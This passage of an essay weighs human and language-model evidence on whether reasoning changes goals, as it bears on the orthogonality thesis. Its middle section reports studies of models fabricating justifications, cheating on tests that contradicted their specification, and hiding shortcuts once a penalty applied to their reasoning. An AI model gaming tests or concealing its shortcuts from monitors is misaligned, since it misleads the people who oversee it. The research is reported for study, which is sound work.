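Other attempts to persuade people to eat less meat have mostly done worse. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) tested a 20-minute film in three randomised experiments. Viewers said they intended to eat much less meat, but the study found no change in what they ate. In 2025 Seth Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur combined the results of randomised experiments that measured consumption and not just intentions, and found a tiny average effect of about 0.07 standard deviations. A class may work better than a film because students have to discuss the argument and hear replies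 to their objections, but nobody has tested this directly.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues also chose a favourable topic. Most philosophers who write about factory farming think it is better to eat less factory-farmed meat, many Californian students were already unsure about it, and a student who is persuaded can act on the argument at her next meal. A student persuaded to be more honest or less vain would have no such obvious next step.

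### Arguments for giving money away

The students in the charity group read an article by Singer, who argues that people should give the money they spend on luxuries to organisations that save lives. The article seems to have had no benefit and may have backfired. These students averaged −0.33 on a scale from −3 to +3 when asked whether they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries, while students in the meat group averaged 0.04. Perhaps the charity group resented the criticism. They may also have understood better what they would have to give up, since Singer counts restaurant meals as luxuries. The researchers did not measure whether the students gave anything to charity.

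There is little earlier research on ethics classes. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found only four studies of much use, two on honesty in the laboratory and two on donations to student charities. Together they suggested no overall effect, but he thought the evidence was too limited to draw a conclusion.

Arguments have had more effect when people could give money immediately. In 2020 Matthew Lindauer, Singer and colleagues tested Singer's argument that if you would save a child drowning in a shallow pond, you should also help children dying far away. They added an evolutionary explanation of why people care less about distant victims. The argument increased donations about as much as a picture of a single child in need did, and using both did not increase donations significantly more than using one.

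Schwitzgebel and Cushman later held a contest to find an argument that would persuade people to give to charity. Participants had a 10% chance of winning $10 and decided beforehand how much they would donate if they won. Those who read the winning entry, by Singer and Lindauer, promised about $4 on average, compared with about $2.60 for those who read an unrelated text. Given the odds of winning, the extra $1.40 cost each person an average of only 14 cents. The winning entry also described children going blind from a preventable disease, so it appealed to readers' emotions as well as their reason.

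Neither experiment tested whether people gave more a month later without being asked. A person could respond to the drowning child argument without gaining a new final goal, because the argument starts from her existing wish to save a child in front of her and extends it to children she cannot see.

### What changed in the students

Rachels's argument also appeals to a dislike of cruelty that most readers already have. A student who agrees with him might eat less meat because she has learned how farmers treat pigs, or because she now sees that her dislike of cruelty applies to them. The people around her or disgust at the film could also have influenced her.

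If the argument worked by convincing students that eating meat was wrong, their opinions should predict their purchases fairly well. In the second experiment, among students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, 35% of larger purchases contained meat, compared with 50% among other students. The share who thought it unethical had risen by 17 points, from 37% to 54%. Even if the opinion caused the whole 15-point gap in purchases, this shift would explain only about 2.6 points (0.17 × 15) of the 8.9-point drop in meat purchases.

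The calculation treats opinion as yes or no, but some students who already thought eating meat was wrong may have come to feel more strongly about it. A one-line survey question is also a crude measure of what someone believes. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the change came from something other than changed opinions. Some students may have already held the opinion and only now decided to act on it, in which case the class reminded them of a goal they already had.

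Social influence is another possibility. At the end of each class in the second experiment, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall 39% pledged, but the share ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Students whose assistant said he or she was vegetarian were also more likely to pledge than those whose assistant admitted to eating meat. A desire for approval, which may well be an evolved drive, could explain this.

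A desire for approval is a weaker explanation of the purchases, because students mostly made them later and without knowing that researchers would see them. Friends may have been watching in the cafeteria, but in the first experiment the change lasted for weeks after a single class, and very few people in the population were vegetarians. These results do not fit well with the simplest form of the service hypothesis, in which arguments change what people say but not what they do.

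But students could eat less meat without coming to care about pigs for their own sake. If they had gained that final goal, we would expect them to show it elsewhere, for instance by objecting to cruelty in egg farming or paying more for a meal without meat. None of the experiments tested for this. The receipts show many students cutting back a little, as we would expect if a mild concern for animals had come to matter somewhat more relative to their other wants.

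An average could hide a few people who changed much more. Of the 133 students in the first experiment who made enough later purchases to judge, one had bought meat before the class and bought only vegetarian food afterwards. The primatologist Jane Goodall, who says she became a vegetarian after reading *Animal Liberation*, also made a greater sacrifice than most of the students did. But she had already spent years with chimpanzees by then, and she may have cared about animals long before Singer persuaded her to stop eating them.

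## Experiments on language models that justify what they were trained to do

Restaurant receipts showed that students bought less meat after a class, but didn't show which of their wants had changed. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, allow experiments that nobody could run on people. An experimenter can train a particular tendency into a model, read the reasons the model writes, and record its internal activity as it writes them.

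In training by reward, a model attempts many tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps with hard problems because each step can build on earlier ones. If only the answer earns a score, training doesn't require the written steps to describe how the model reached that answer.

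As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers. Researchers can train a simpler program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers what the model will do.

### Predicting an answer before the model gives reasons

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models thousands of multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. Some hints came from a supposed expert, and others from a label marking one choice as correct. In a third version, they inserted an answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it, then asked the model to explain its reasoning. They counted a case as motivated reasoning if the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer and its written reasoning didn't mention the hint.

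The inserted answers had the strongest effect. This version of the experiment closely resembles the choice blindness experiments, in which people defended photographs they had not chosen. The models followed hints least often on algebra problems and much more often on common-sense questions. Kunda's account of human reasoning would predict the same pattern, since it is harder to make a plausible case for a wrong answer in algebra.

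The probes scored 65% to 82% at predicting, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would switch to the hinted answer. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random case of switching above a random case of not switching, so guessing would score 50%. Mirtaheri and Belkin also compared the probes with another language model, which they used to judge from the complete reasoning whether the hint had caused the answer. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as this model, and probes applied afterwards did better.

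If a model has settled on an answer before it starts reasoning, the reasons it writes cannot have produced that answer. But scores of 65% to 82% are well short of perfect, and Mirtaheri and Belkin did not test whether the activity their probes used caused the answers. The probes may partly have detected which questions were difficult for a model, since hints might sway it more easily on those. A model could also follow a hint without having a motive. A student who hears from an expert that the answer is B has good reason to reconsider, and she would be at fault only if she left the expert out of her explanation.

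Settling on an answer first also doesn't imply bias. A person who is asked whether Napoleon owned a telephone knows the answer before she thinks of any reasons, and her reasons may still be good. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models on four kinds of question with two possible answers. The table gives averages across the models, using the same kind of score for the probes.

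| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Probe's score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging social behaviour | 86% | 86% | 99.6% |
| Spotting anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 99.6% |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 72% | 82% | 91% |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 75% |

Where reasoning made little difference to accuracy, the probes predicted the answers almost perfectly. Answers to the logic problems were much harder to predict, so the models seem to have worked some of them out while writing. Answers that the probes predicted could still change. When the researchers replaced the models' correct reasoning about anachronisms with misleading reasoning, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

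### Changing a decision from the inside

In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues tested whether the internal activity that predicts a model's decision also helps to cause it. They studied two models that had to decide whether to use a tool, such as a weather service. Probes predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, with scores above 90%. The researchers then calculated the average difference in internal activity between decisions to use a tool and decisions not to, and added or subtracted it while the models worked. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and whether the difference was added or subtracted. Adding an unrelated difference of similar size reversed no decisions.

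In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available changed the volume. Normally the model wrote that it could not play the song. With its activity altered, it wrote that the tool only changed the volume, but then concluded that the right way to play the song was to set the volume to 100. Its position was similar to that of the split-brain patient who explained why he had pointed to a shovel.

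Such inventions were common but not universal. Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed one model towards using tools and had two other language models classify its responses. In one test, the two classifiers agreed on how to classify 58 reversed decisions, and in 53 of these they found that the model had invented facts or intentions to support its choice. When the researchers pushed the same model away from using tools, it mostly wrote longer, more hesitant reasoning instead. The second model they studied kept its original decision in 89 of 100 cases when pushed away from tools in that test.

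Cox and colleagues pushed models towards wrong answers in much the same way. One model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player, then gave the answer this claim supported. In other cases the models stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. Cox and colleagues tried only one model that was specially trained to reason before answering, and the method had little success with it. Both of Esakkiraja and colleagues' models, however, were of this type.

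### Excuses for breaking rules

In the experiments above, a hint or a direct alteration produced the answer. A tendency acquired in training more closely resembles a lasting human motive. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that models trained towards an objective that conflicted with their written rules increasingly wrote justifications for breaking those rules. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that training by reward can favour such reasoning even when nobody scores the reasoning itself.

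Howe and Carroll point out that motivated reasoning can still be faithful, meaning that the text accurately records how the model reached its answer. That process may still be biased, just as Dana might sincerely report every step by which she talked herself into keeping the newspaper seller's money.

*Trilemma* (2026) describes reasoning of this kind in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. In one scenario, two workers had privately refused to work with a third. An agent acknowledged that a statement it was considering was false, then concluded "it's not a lie".

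*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compares AI agents' excuses with those that the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza collected from human offenders in 1957. Seven models worked on tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five cheated, in 88% of the relevant attempts. They often accepted the rule in general but treated the current case as an exception, or decided that the tests were what counted. When the researchers added one sentence to clarify which instruction took priority, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts.

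Such a complete change suggests that much of the cheating came from unclear instructions. A model with a strong tendency to pass tests by any means would probably have cheated at least occasionally after the clarification. Or the models may have had such a tendency but needed an excuse to act on it, which the clarification removed.

### Political loyalty and ability

Kahan's experiments relied on people's existing loyalty to a party, which a model may not have. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four studies of political opinion involving 8,558 people. Some versions of the materials encouraged readers to side with their party, and others encouraged accuracy. No model's opinions varied across the versions much like people's did. Many comparisons were impossible because the models too often failed to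 give an opinion.

In their main tests, Pate and colleagues did not ask the models to play a character. They cite earlier work, including a 2025 study by Saloni Dash and colleagues, that found something closer to human motivated reasoning when researchers assigned models a political affiliation or other personal traits. One explanation is that a model must have a side before it can favour that side. But a model that answers as a Republican may only be predicting what a Republican would say, and its answers would then describe human bias.

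None of these studies set out to test whether more capable models rationalize less. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, the smallest of the three models followed hints most often, but the models came from different companies and were trained differently. A larger model may also be less likely to follow a misleading hint just because it can answer the question without it. Similarly, numerate people read more tables correctly without being any less partisan. A better test would compare models that differ only in size, using questions that are equally hard for each model.

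### When mentioning a shortcut is penalized

Trivers argued that people hide motives from themselves because revealing those motives to others would harm their interests. A language model can also lose reward for what it reveals, as happened by accident during training at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

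Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, with a penalty on the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often.

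If the 26% rise in signs means 26% more shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model therefore still mentioned most of its shortcuts, though it seems to have written less about them. The penalty on the reasoning may not be why shortcuts became more common, since training by reward can teach shortcuts without such a penalty.

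As in Trivers's theory, penalizing disclosure made it less likely but didn't stop the conduct. However, Trivers's deceivers gain by sincerely believing something false. In Google's run the penalty applied to the words, so training could reduce the penalty just by making those words rarer. The figures contain no evidence that the model came to represent its shortcuts as honest work. A person can also keep quiet about a motive she knows she has.

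Mirtaheri and Belkin's results come a little closer to Trivers's idea that the mind stores a truth it does not express. In two of their three models, probes could identify the hinted answer at the end of the reasoning with over 86% accuracy, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. But the hint was still in the text the model was working from, and the probes could also identify the hinted answer when the model had not followed the hint. The results therefore show that the models represented the hint, but not that they were hiding the reason for their answers from themselves.

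### Limits of the comparison with people

A model's trained tendencies come from the text it learned from and the scores it received, not from evolution. Like evolved drives, they need not include a wish for whatever produced them. For example, a model that has learned to take shortcuts need not have the score as a goal. This similarity is no reason to think that a model feels anything like hunger or ambition.

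These experiments also did not show that models have beliefs or motives in the human sense, which a model would need in order to deceive itself. When researchers call a model's reasoning "motivated", they are mostly describing cases where something influences the model's answer and its written reasoning gives other grounds for it.

Models also learn to write from human text, which is full of excuses, so we would expect their excuses to sound like people's even if the causes were quite different. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence about why people rationalize. It is also weak evidence that any intelligent system would rationalize, since one that had never learned from human writing might not.

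The experiments provide even less evidence about whether reasoning can change goals. In several of them, an argument or a clearer instruction changed what a model answered or did, but nobody checked whether its underlying tendencies had changed. In a closer counterpart to the ethics classes, researchers would train a tendency into a model, have the model examine reasons against it, and train it further on what it wrote. They could then test whether the tendency had weakened in new situations where nobody mentioned those reasons.

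## Does the human evidence support the orthogonality thesis?

People remain the best-studied example of general intelligence until someone trains a goal into a language model and lets it reason about whether to keep that goal. Both sides of the dispute about AI goals can use evidence about people. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes revise their goals. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can cite the fairness experiments, in which people often used their intelligence to excuse what they already wanted to do.

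### The argument from human reasoning

The defender's argument would have two premises and two conclusions:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. Human reflection mostly serves drives that people did not choose, and leaves those drives as they were.
3. So general intelligence does not ensure that an agent will revise its final goals.
4. So more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

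Premise 1 is true by definition, because "general intelligence" here means the broad range of human abilities. Most of the evidence for premise 2, the service hypothesis, concerns beliefs and excuses. In the lawsuit and debating studies, for example, nobody asked people to examine their wish to win. The classes on meat came closer to testing final goals, but did not show whether students had gained a new one. This research contains few clear cases of reflection changing a final goal, partly because hardly anyone has looked for them.

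Premise 2 is much stronger than conclusion 3 requires. A single capable person who reflects on a bad goal and keeps it would show that general intelligence does not ensure that an agent revises its bad goals. Müller and Cannon could accept that conclusion, since they claim only that a generally intelligent agent could reflect on its goals and might revise them.

The step to conclusion 4 is much weaker. Humans cover a small range of intelligence and have similar drives, most of which they have good reasons to keep. A mother who reflects on her love for her children and keeps it may simply have found nothing wrong with it. Better evidence would come from people who had a pointless final goal, thought hard about it and kept it. Müller and Cannon expect the opposite, saying that a person brought up to count grains of sand or to maximise paperclips could reflect on that goal and revise it. Nobody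 has raised a child this way, so neither side has the evidence it needs.

The thesis may still be true even if the argument fails, because Bostrom based the thesis on his definition of intelligence, which doesn't depend on how people behave.

### Four ways of keeping a goal

Müller and Cannon list four ways an intelligent agent might keep pursuing a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect but never do so, reflect but never revise its goals, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They think all four conflict with what we know about people.

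In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers each possibility for a superintelligent AI. The table sets his answers beside the evidence about people.

| Possibility | Häggström on a superintelligent AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot reflect on its goals | False, because it could do anything that humans can | They can, though they often mistake their own motives |
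| Can reflect but never does | Probably false, but nobody knows how often it would | Haidt thought private moral reflection was rare |
| Reflects but never revises | True, apart from a few special situations | Some change their opinions and habits, but it is unclear whether their final goals change |
| Revises but does not act | False, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts towards | Common, as with ethicists who condemn eating meat but eat it |

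The last row depends on what we mean by a goal. On Häggström's definition, an ethicist who condemns meat but keeps eating it has not changed her goals. Müller and Cannon would call this weakness of will. They allow that an AI might also see that its goals were wrong but have no motive to change them, but they say that anyone who assumes this needs to argue for it.

The main disagreement is over whether an agent that reflects would ever revise its goals. Häggström imagines an AI that wants only paperclips and is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would almost always lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal. It would make an exception if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it and every paperclip in reach unless it rewrote its goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips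 if it did. Rewriting its goal would then lead to more paperclips than refusing.

Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that an AI could work out that it can't win at Go if someone turns it off, but couldn't work out that killing everyone is bad. Häggström replies that the AI could consider both claims and reject the second. He argues that greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone need not be bad, and a clever AI will see that. If it means "increasing suffering", the AI may agree that killing everyone is bad and not care.

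The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximising AI could not recognise a worthier goal and adopt it. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal. One could explain away any human example in the same way, by saying that a woman who gave up meat for the sake of pigs must have had some deeper goal all along. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because he assumes that such fixed final goals are possible. To use people as evidence for either side, we need a way to identify their final goals other than seeing which ones survive reflection.

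Häggström thinks people change their goals more because they are confused than because they are intelligent. In his view, they cannot see clearly what their final goals are, or whether they have any, so they try one life goal after another and are easy to influence. The closest human equivalent he can find to a single-minded AI is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. The choice blindness experiments, in which people defended moral opinions they had rejected minutes earlier, fit his explanation well. Confusion explains the results of the classes on meat less completely. Students who studied meat bought less of it and students who studied charity didn't, so what they learned mattered, even if uncertainty about their goals made them easier to influence.

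### Basic drives as final goals

The philosopher Leonard Dung defends the orthogonality thesis in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, mainly by arguing that understanding morality is different from wanting to be moral. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than anyone and still care only about paperclips. Müller and Cannon's example of human goal revision is also a problem for Dung. If people often change their final goals after thinking about them, a defender of the thesis has to explain why a superintelligence would not.

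One of Dung's replies is that people's final goals may be their basic biological drives. People do not revise their goals of eating or breathing, and an AI's desire for paperclips might be just as basic. This would support premise 2, but it makes "final goal" much narrower than in Bostrom's thesis. A man can love the view of a river for its own sake, although that love is hardly a biological drive. If only basic drives count as final goals, people could change their religion, politics and treatment of animals without changing any final goal. These are the changes other people would care about. Two people with the same need for food, company and respect may become a nurse and a gangster, so even if drives are fixed, reflection has a good deal of room to make someone more or less dangerous.

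Dung's other reply is that humans and AI systems may differ. Developers train many AI systems to maximise a reward, and a system can become excellent at earning almost any reward they choose. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by circling indefinitely instead of playing as intended. If the reward determines a system's final goals, those goals do not depend on its skill. However, a system trained with a reward need not have that reward as its goal. Dung also leaves open whether developers could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence with any reward they choose, and whether the argument applies to other kinds of training.

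If defenders of the orthogonality thesis argue that people are too unlike AI for human changes of heart to count against it, they cannot use other evidence from people, such as self-deception, to support it.

### Conflicting drives and mistaken reasoning

Müller and Cannon point out that people often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another. Suppose the meat eater could take a pill that removed her taste for pork. She values the pleasure of eating pork at 4, and her dislike of cruelty counts 5 against it. She would refuse the pill if she judged only by her taste for pork, but she would take it if she judged by everything she now wants. Häggström's paperclip maximiser has only one goal, so it has nothing to weigh against making paperclips.

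The reasoning that keeps a single goal stable therefore doesn't protect each of a person's goals from the others. The result depends on how strong the goals are. If her dislike of cruelty counted only 3, she would refuse the pill. Even when she takes it, she is acting on a concern she already had. On the service hypothesis, one drive has outweighed another, while on the revision hypothesis, she has thought about a final goal and given it up. Both descriptions are accurate. An AI with several conflicting goals might change in the same way, so the paperclip example may be a poor guide to such an AI.

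Research on hypocrisy shows that self-interest also competes with other motives. When people can't find an excuse, their wish to be fair, or at least to seem fair, limits what they will do for money, whatever the source of that wish.

Self-deception raises a different problem for the argument, because it often makes people worse at reaching their goals. The law students' optimism led to higher legal fees, and people who gave convenient answers in the news quiz lost money. Trivers would say that they gain more by convincing others, but in the Munich experiment this gain was small. Self-deceived people are therefore not clear examples of great skill at pursuing a fixed goal.

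People may also keep bad goals because they reason badly about themselves. A woman who doesn't know that she wants status will never ask whether it is worth wanting. If she could see her motives clearly, she might want to change them. An AI that understood itself better than people understand themselves might therefore revise its goals more often, or it might, as Häggström expects, see exactly what it wanted and keep that goal. We cannot tell which from studies of people, but those studies do suggest that a little more ordinary reasoning ability would not cure self-deception, since better reasoners are about as biased as everyone else.

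### Siding with the person against the genes

Stanovich takes a more hopeful view of reflection in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). Following Dawkins, Stanovich describes people as vehicles that genes built to copy themselves, but argues that people can use science and analytic thought to "define their own autonomous goals". On this view, what is good for a person can differ from what would spread her genes, and she can pursue her own good instead. A review in *Prospect* gives the example of contraception, but couples who use it may just be following an evolved drive, without reflecting.

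Stanovich describes a more relevant process in his later book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, which *Stanovich on CEV* quotes at length. He starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. Frankfurt called creatures without such desires wantons. John, for example, is a smoker who prefers to smoke but would prefer not to have that preference. He can then ask which of the two preferences matters more to him. If it is the wish to be free of the habit, he may join a programme to help him stop and stay away from smoky bars. If it is smoking, that wish may gradually fade.

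Some philosophers treat a person's highest-level desire as the true self, but Stanovich thinks that no level has special authority. He uses Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing a boat at sea, who must stand on some planks while they replace others, even though the planks they stand on may be rotten. John's higher judgement could also be the mistaken one, for instance if he had picked up a harmful idea from other people.

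John's case shows how reflection could weaken a desire, but he may be acting on an older desire to stay alive. If so, he has changed his means to a goal he already had. A review of Stanovich's book *The Robot's Rebellion*, published under the same title, raises the broader worry that the rebellion may itself be the work of genes and of ideas spreading through society. This objection isn't decisive, because every change of goal has some cause. It matters more whether good reasons were among the causes, and whether John would have changed without them.

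### Where reasoning leads

Singer (1981) argues in *The Expanding Circle* that reasoning regularly leads people beyond their existing interests, and concludes that "reason can master our genes". Such a pattern would be surprising if reasoning only defended those interests. He compares reasoning to an escalator, where someone may step on intending to go a few metres and find it hard to get off before the end. People who live in groups have to justify what they do to one another. "It benefits me" will not persuade anyone else, so they appeal to impartial principles. Once they reason like this, they have no good answer to why outsiders should count for less.

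Singer gives the historical example of Plato, who argued that Greeks at war should not enslave other Greeks but still allowed them to enslave foreigners. Another of his examples is France, which once confiscated the property of foreigners who died there. It abolished this law in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood, soon limited the change to citizens of countries that treated French citizens equally well, and dropped that condition in 1819. Singer also cites Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of race in America. Myrdal observed that a white American was not free to "manage his rationalizations as he pleases", because other people challenged them by appealing to values everyone claimed to share.

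Myrdal's observation fits Mercier and Sperber's theory, in which people judge others' arguments more strictly than their own. The French example is less clear, because a country may also gain by making foreigners feel safe owning property there. Singer admitted that fully impartial ethics was still far from accepted in practice. Thirty years later, in Project Syndicate, he still thought that moral concern had widened over history and that the development of reason could lead people away from selfishness.

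Singer expects rational, social beings anywhere in the universe to tend towards impartiality, though he adds that the obstacles could be much greater for some than for us. The beings must be social because his argument starts with people who have to justify themselves to others. A superintelligence that could ignore everyone else might never begin the reasoning that leads to impartiality. It might also see that its interests are no more important than anyone else's from an impartial point of view, but have no wish to take that point of view. Singer could not reply that it was ignoring an objective value, because in *The Expanding Circle* he found it mysterious how anything could give us reasons to act independently of our own desires.

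*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) gives a further reason to doubt that reflection leads every mind to the same values. Street argues that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, to help their families and to repay kindness. There is no society where most people think they owe more to strangers than to their own children, or that someone's kindness is a reason to harm him. Chimpanzees seem to have simpler versions of some of these tendencies, and our ability to step back and question them came much later. Street also counts culture and rational reflection among the influences on people's moral opinions, and doesn't think genes fix those opinions.

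Street argues against moral realism, by which she means the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. If natural selection shaped our moral judgements without any connection to moral truths, most of those judgements are probably wrong. Realists could reply that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, but Street thinks this is bad science. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, and we do not need moral truths to explain that. She stresses that her argument depends on partly speculative claims about evolution.

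Street concludes that moral truths depend on what we value, not that all our values are mistaken. Her account still creates a problem for people who expect a superintelligence to reason its way to good goals. We can judge one value only by relying on others, and natural selection has influenced many of those too. An AI that started with different values might reflect just as carefully and reach different conclusions. Singer could answer that concern for distant strangers is hard to explain by natural selection, so reason must sometimes lead people to values that evolution alone did not give them. That would show that reflection can change people's values, but not that it would lead an AI to the same ones.

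### Moral truth and moral motivation

Häggström describes three conditions, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", that would together make a superintelligence good. Objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to compel it to act on them. He doubts that all three hold but does not think we can rule it out. Even if they did, people might not be safe, because the true morality might favour replacing us with something happier.

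In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. In the strong form Dung considers, internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has a reason or a motive to do it. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are less likely to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that a moral judgement gives a person some motivation, which other desires may outweigh.

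The evidence from ethics professors fits that weaker view. Those who condemned eating meat ate it less often, so their opinion may have motivated them, but it didn't compel them, because some still ate meat.

Dung argues that even strong internalism would give us little protection. Philosophers have long discussed amoralists, people who understand morality well but feel no motive to follow it. Strong internalists say that such people don't sincerely judge anything to be wrong, perhaps because they use moral words without fully meaning them. They could say the same of an AI that announced that killing was wrong and then killed everyone. This would change how we describe the AI's statement, but it wouldn't make the AI any less likely to kill.

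### Learning about morality and the world together

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) suggests that intelligence and ethical sensitivity may develop together. To make sense of the world, an infant has to understand the people around her, including people who want things that she doesn't. She also has to trust them before she has proof that they deserve it, or she would never find out whom to trust. In their second year, children will help a stranger finish a task without reward. At three or four, they question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

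Railton treats cooperation as part of general intelligence because people learn much of what they know from others, through language and shared work. If he is right, removing an agent's ethical sensitivity would also damage its ability to solve problems. He cites research on psychopaths, who tend to have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad results, even for themselves.

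Railton acknowledges that people with "Machiavellian" personalities are an important exception. They can be quite intelligent by ordinary measures, and some succeed for a long time by exploiting others. He answers that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one, and that no known human community consists mostly of Machiavellian people. But an AI may not need to build such a community, because it can learn from what cooperative people have already written without having been cooperative itself.

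Infants' readiness to help may also come from an evolved drive rather than from learning how the world works. As Railton notes, children come to prefer familiar people and later members of their own group, so learning about other people does not make them impartial.

Railton's proposal is technically compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because an AI might still become highly intelligent in some unusual way without becoming ethical. Dung accepts this but points out that the proposal would make a superintelligence with bad goals unlikely. He again replies that moral understanding does not bring moral motivation. That may be true, but Railton uses "ethical sensitivity" to mean the ability both to notice harm and to respond properly to it. Pointing out that noticing harm is different from caring about it does not settle whether learning to notice harm usually leads an agent to care.

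### Possible agents and likely ones

Bostrom's thesis is only that clever agents with bad goals are possible. His argument does not establish the much stronger claim that an agent's intelligence is no evidence of what it is likely to want, though readers could easily take the thesis that way because "orthogonal" often means uncorrelated in statistics. The thesis could be true whether only one in a million of the superintelligent systems that people might build had murderous goals or nearly all of them did.

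People provide modest evidence for the claim about what is possible. Intelligent Machiavellians can reflect on their goals and still have bad ones, so the ability to reflect does not necessarily make an agent good. But greed and ambition are ordinary human motives, and there is no human example of high intelligence devoted to counting sand. Müller and Cannon's examples of agents revising their goals do not refute the thesis, because there could still be other agents that never would.

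The human evidence is mixed on whether greater intelligence is likely to bring good goals. Better reasoners are about as biased as other people, and ethics professors behave much like their colleagues, so it would be unwise to rely on intelligence alone to give an AI good goals. However, the people in these studies differ only a little in ability, and a superintelligence would differ from all of us far more. On the other side, some students bought less meat after studying an argument against eating it, and moral concern has widened over the centuries. Both changes went in the direction the arguments supported, but both began with people who already disliked cruelty.

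Häggström, crediting the researcher Stuart Armstrong, suggests thinking of an agent's changing goals as a path that may end at some stable point. If the orthogonality thesis is right, most goals could be end points. If all three of Häggström's conditions for a good superintelligence hold, the only end point is the goal that true morality prescribes. There could also be a moderate number of end points, and an agent might reach whichever was closest to where it began.

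Human reflection cannot show how many end points reflection can lead to, because evolution gave people similar drives and they all start close together. If people came to agree after long reflection, the reason might be that every mind would reach that end point, or that it was the nearest one to them. Häggström says that if the number of end points is moderate, AI developers would have to find out which ones are good for us and start an AI's goals close enough to one of those.
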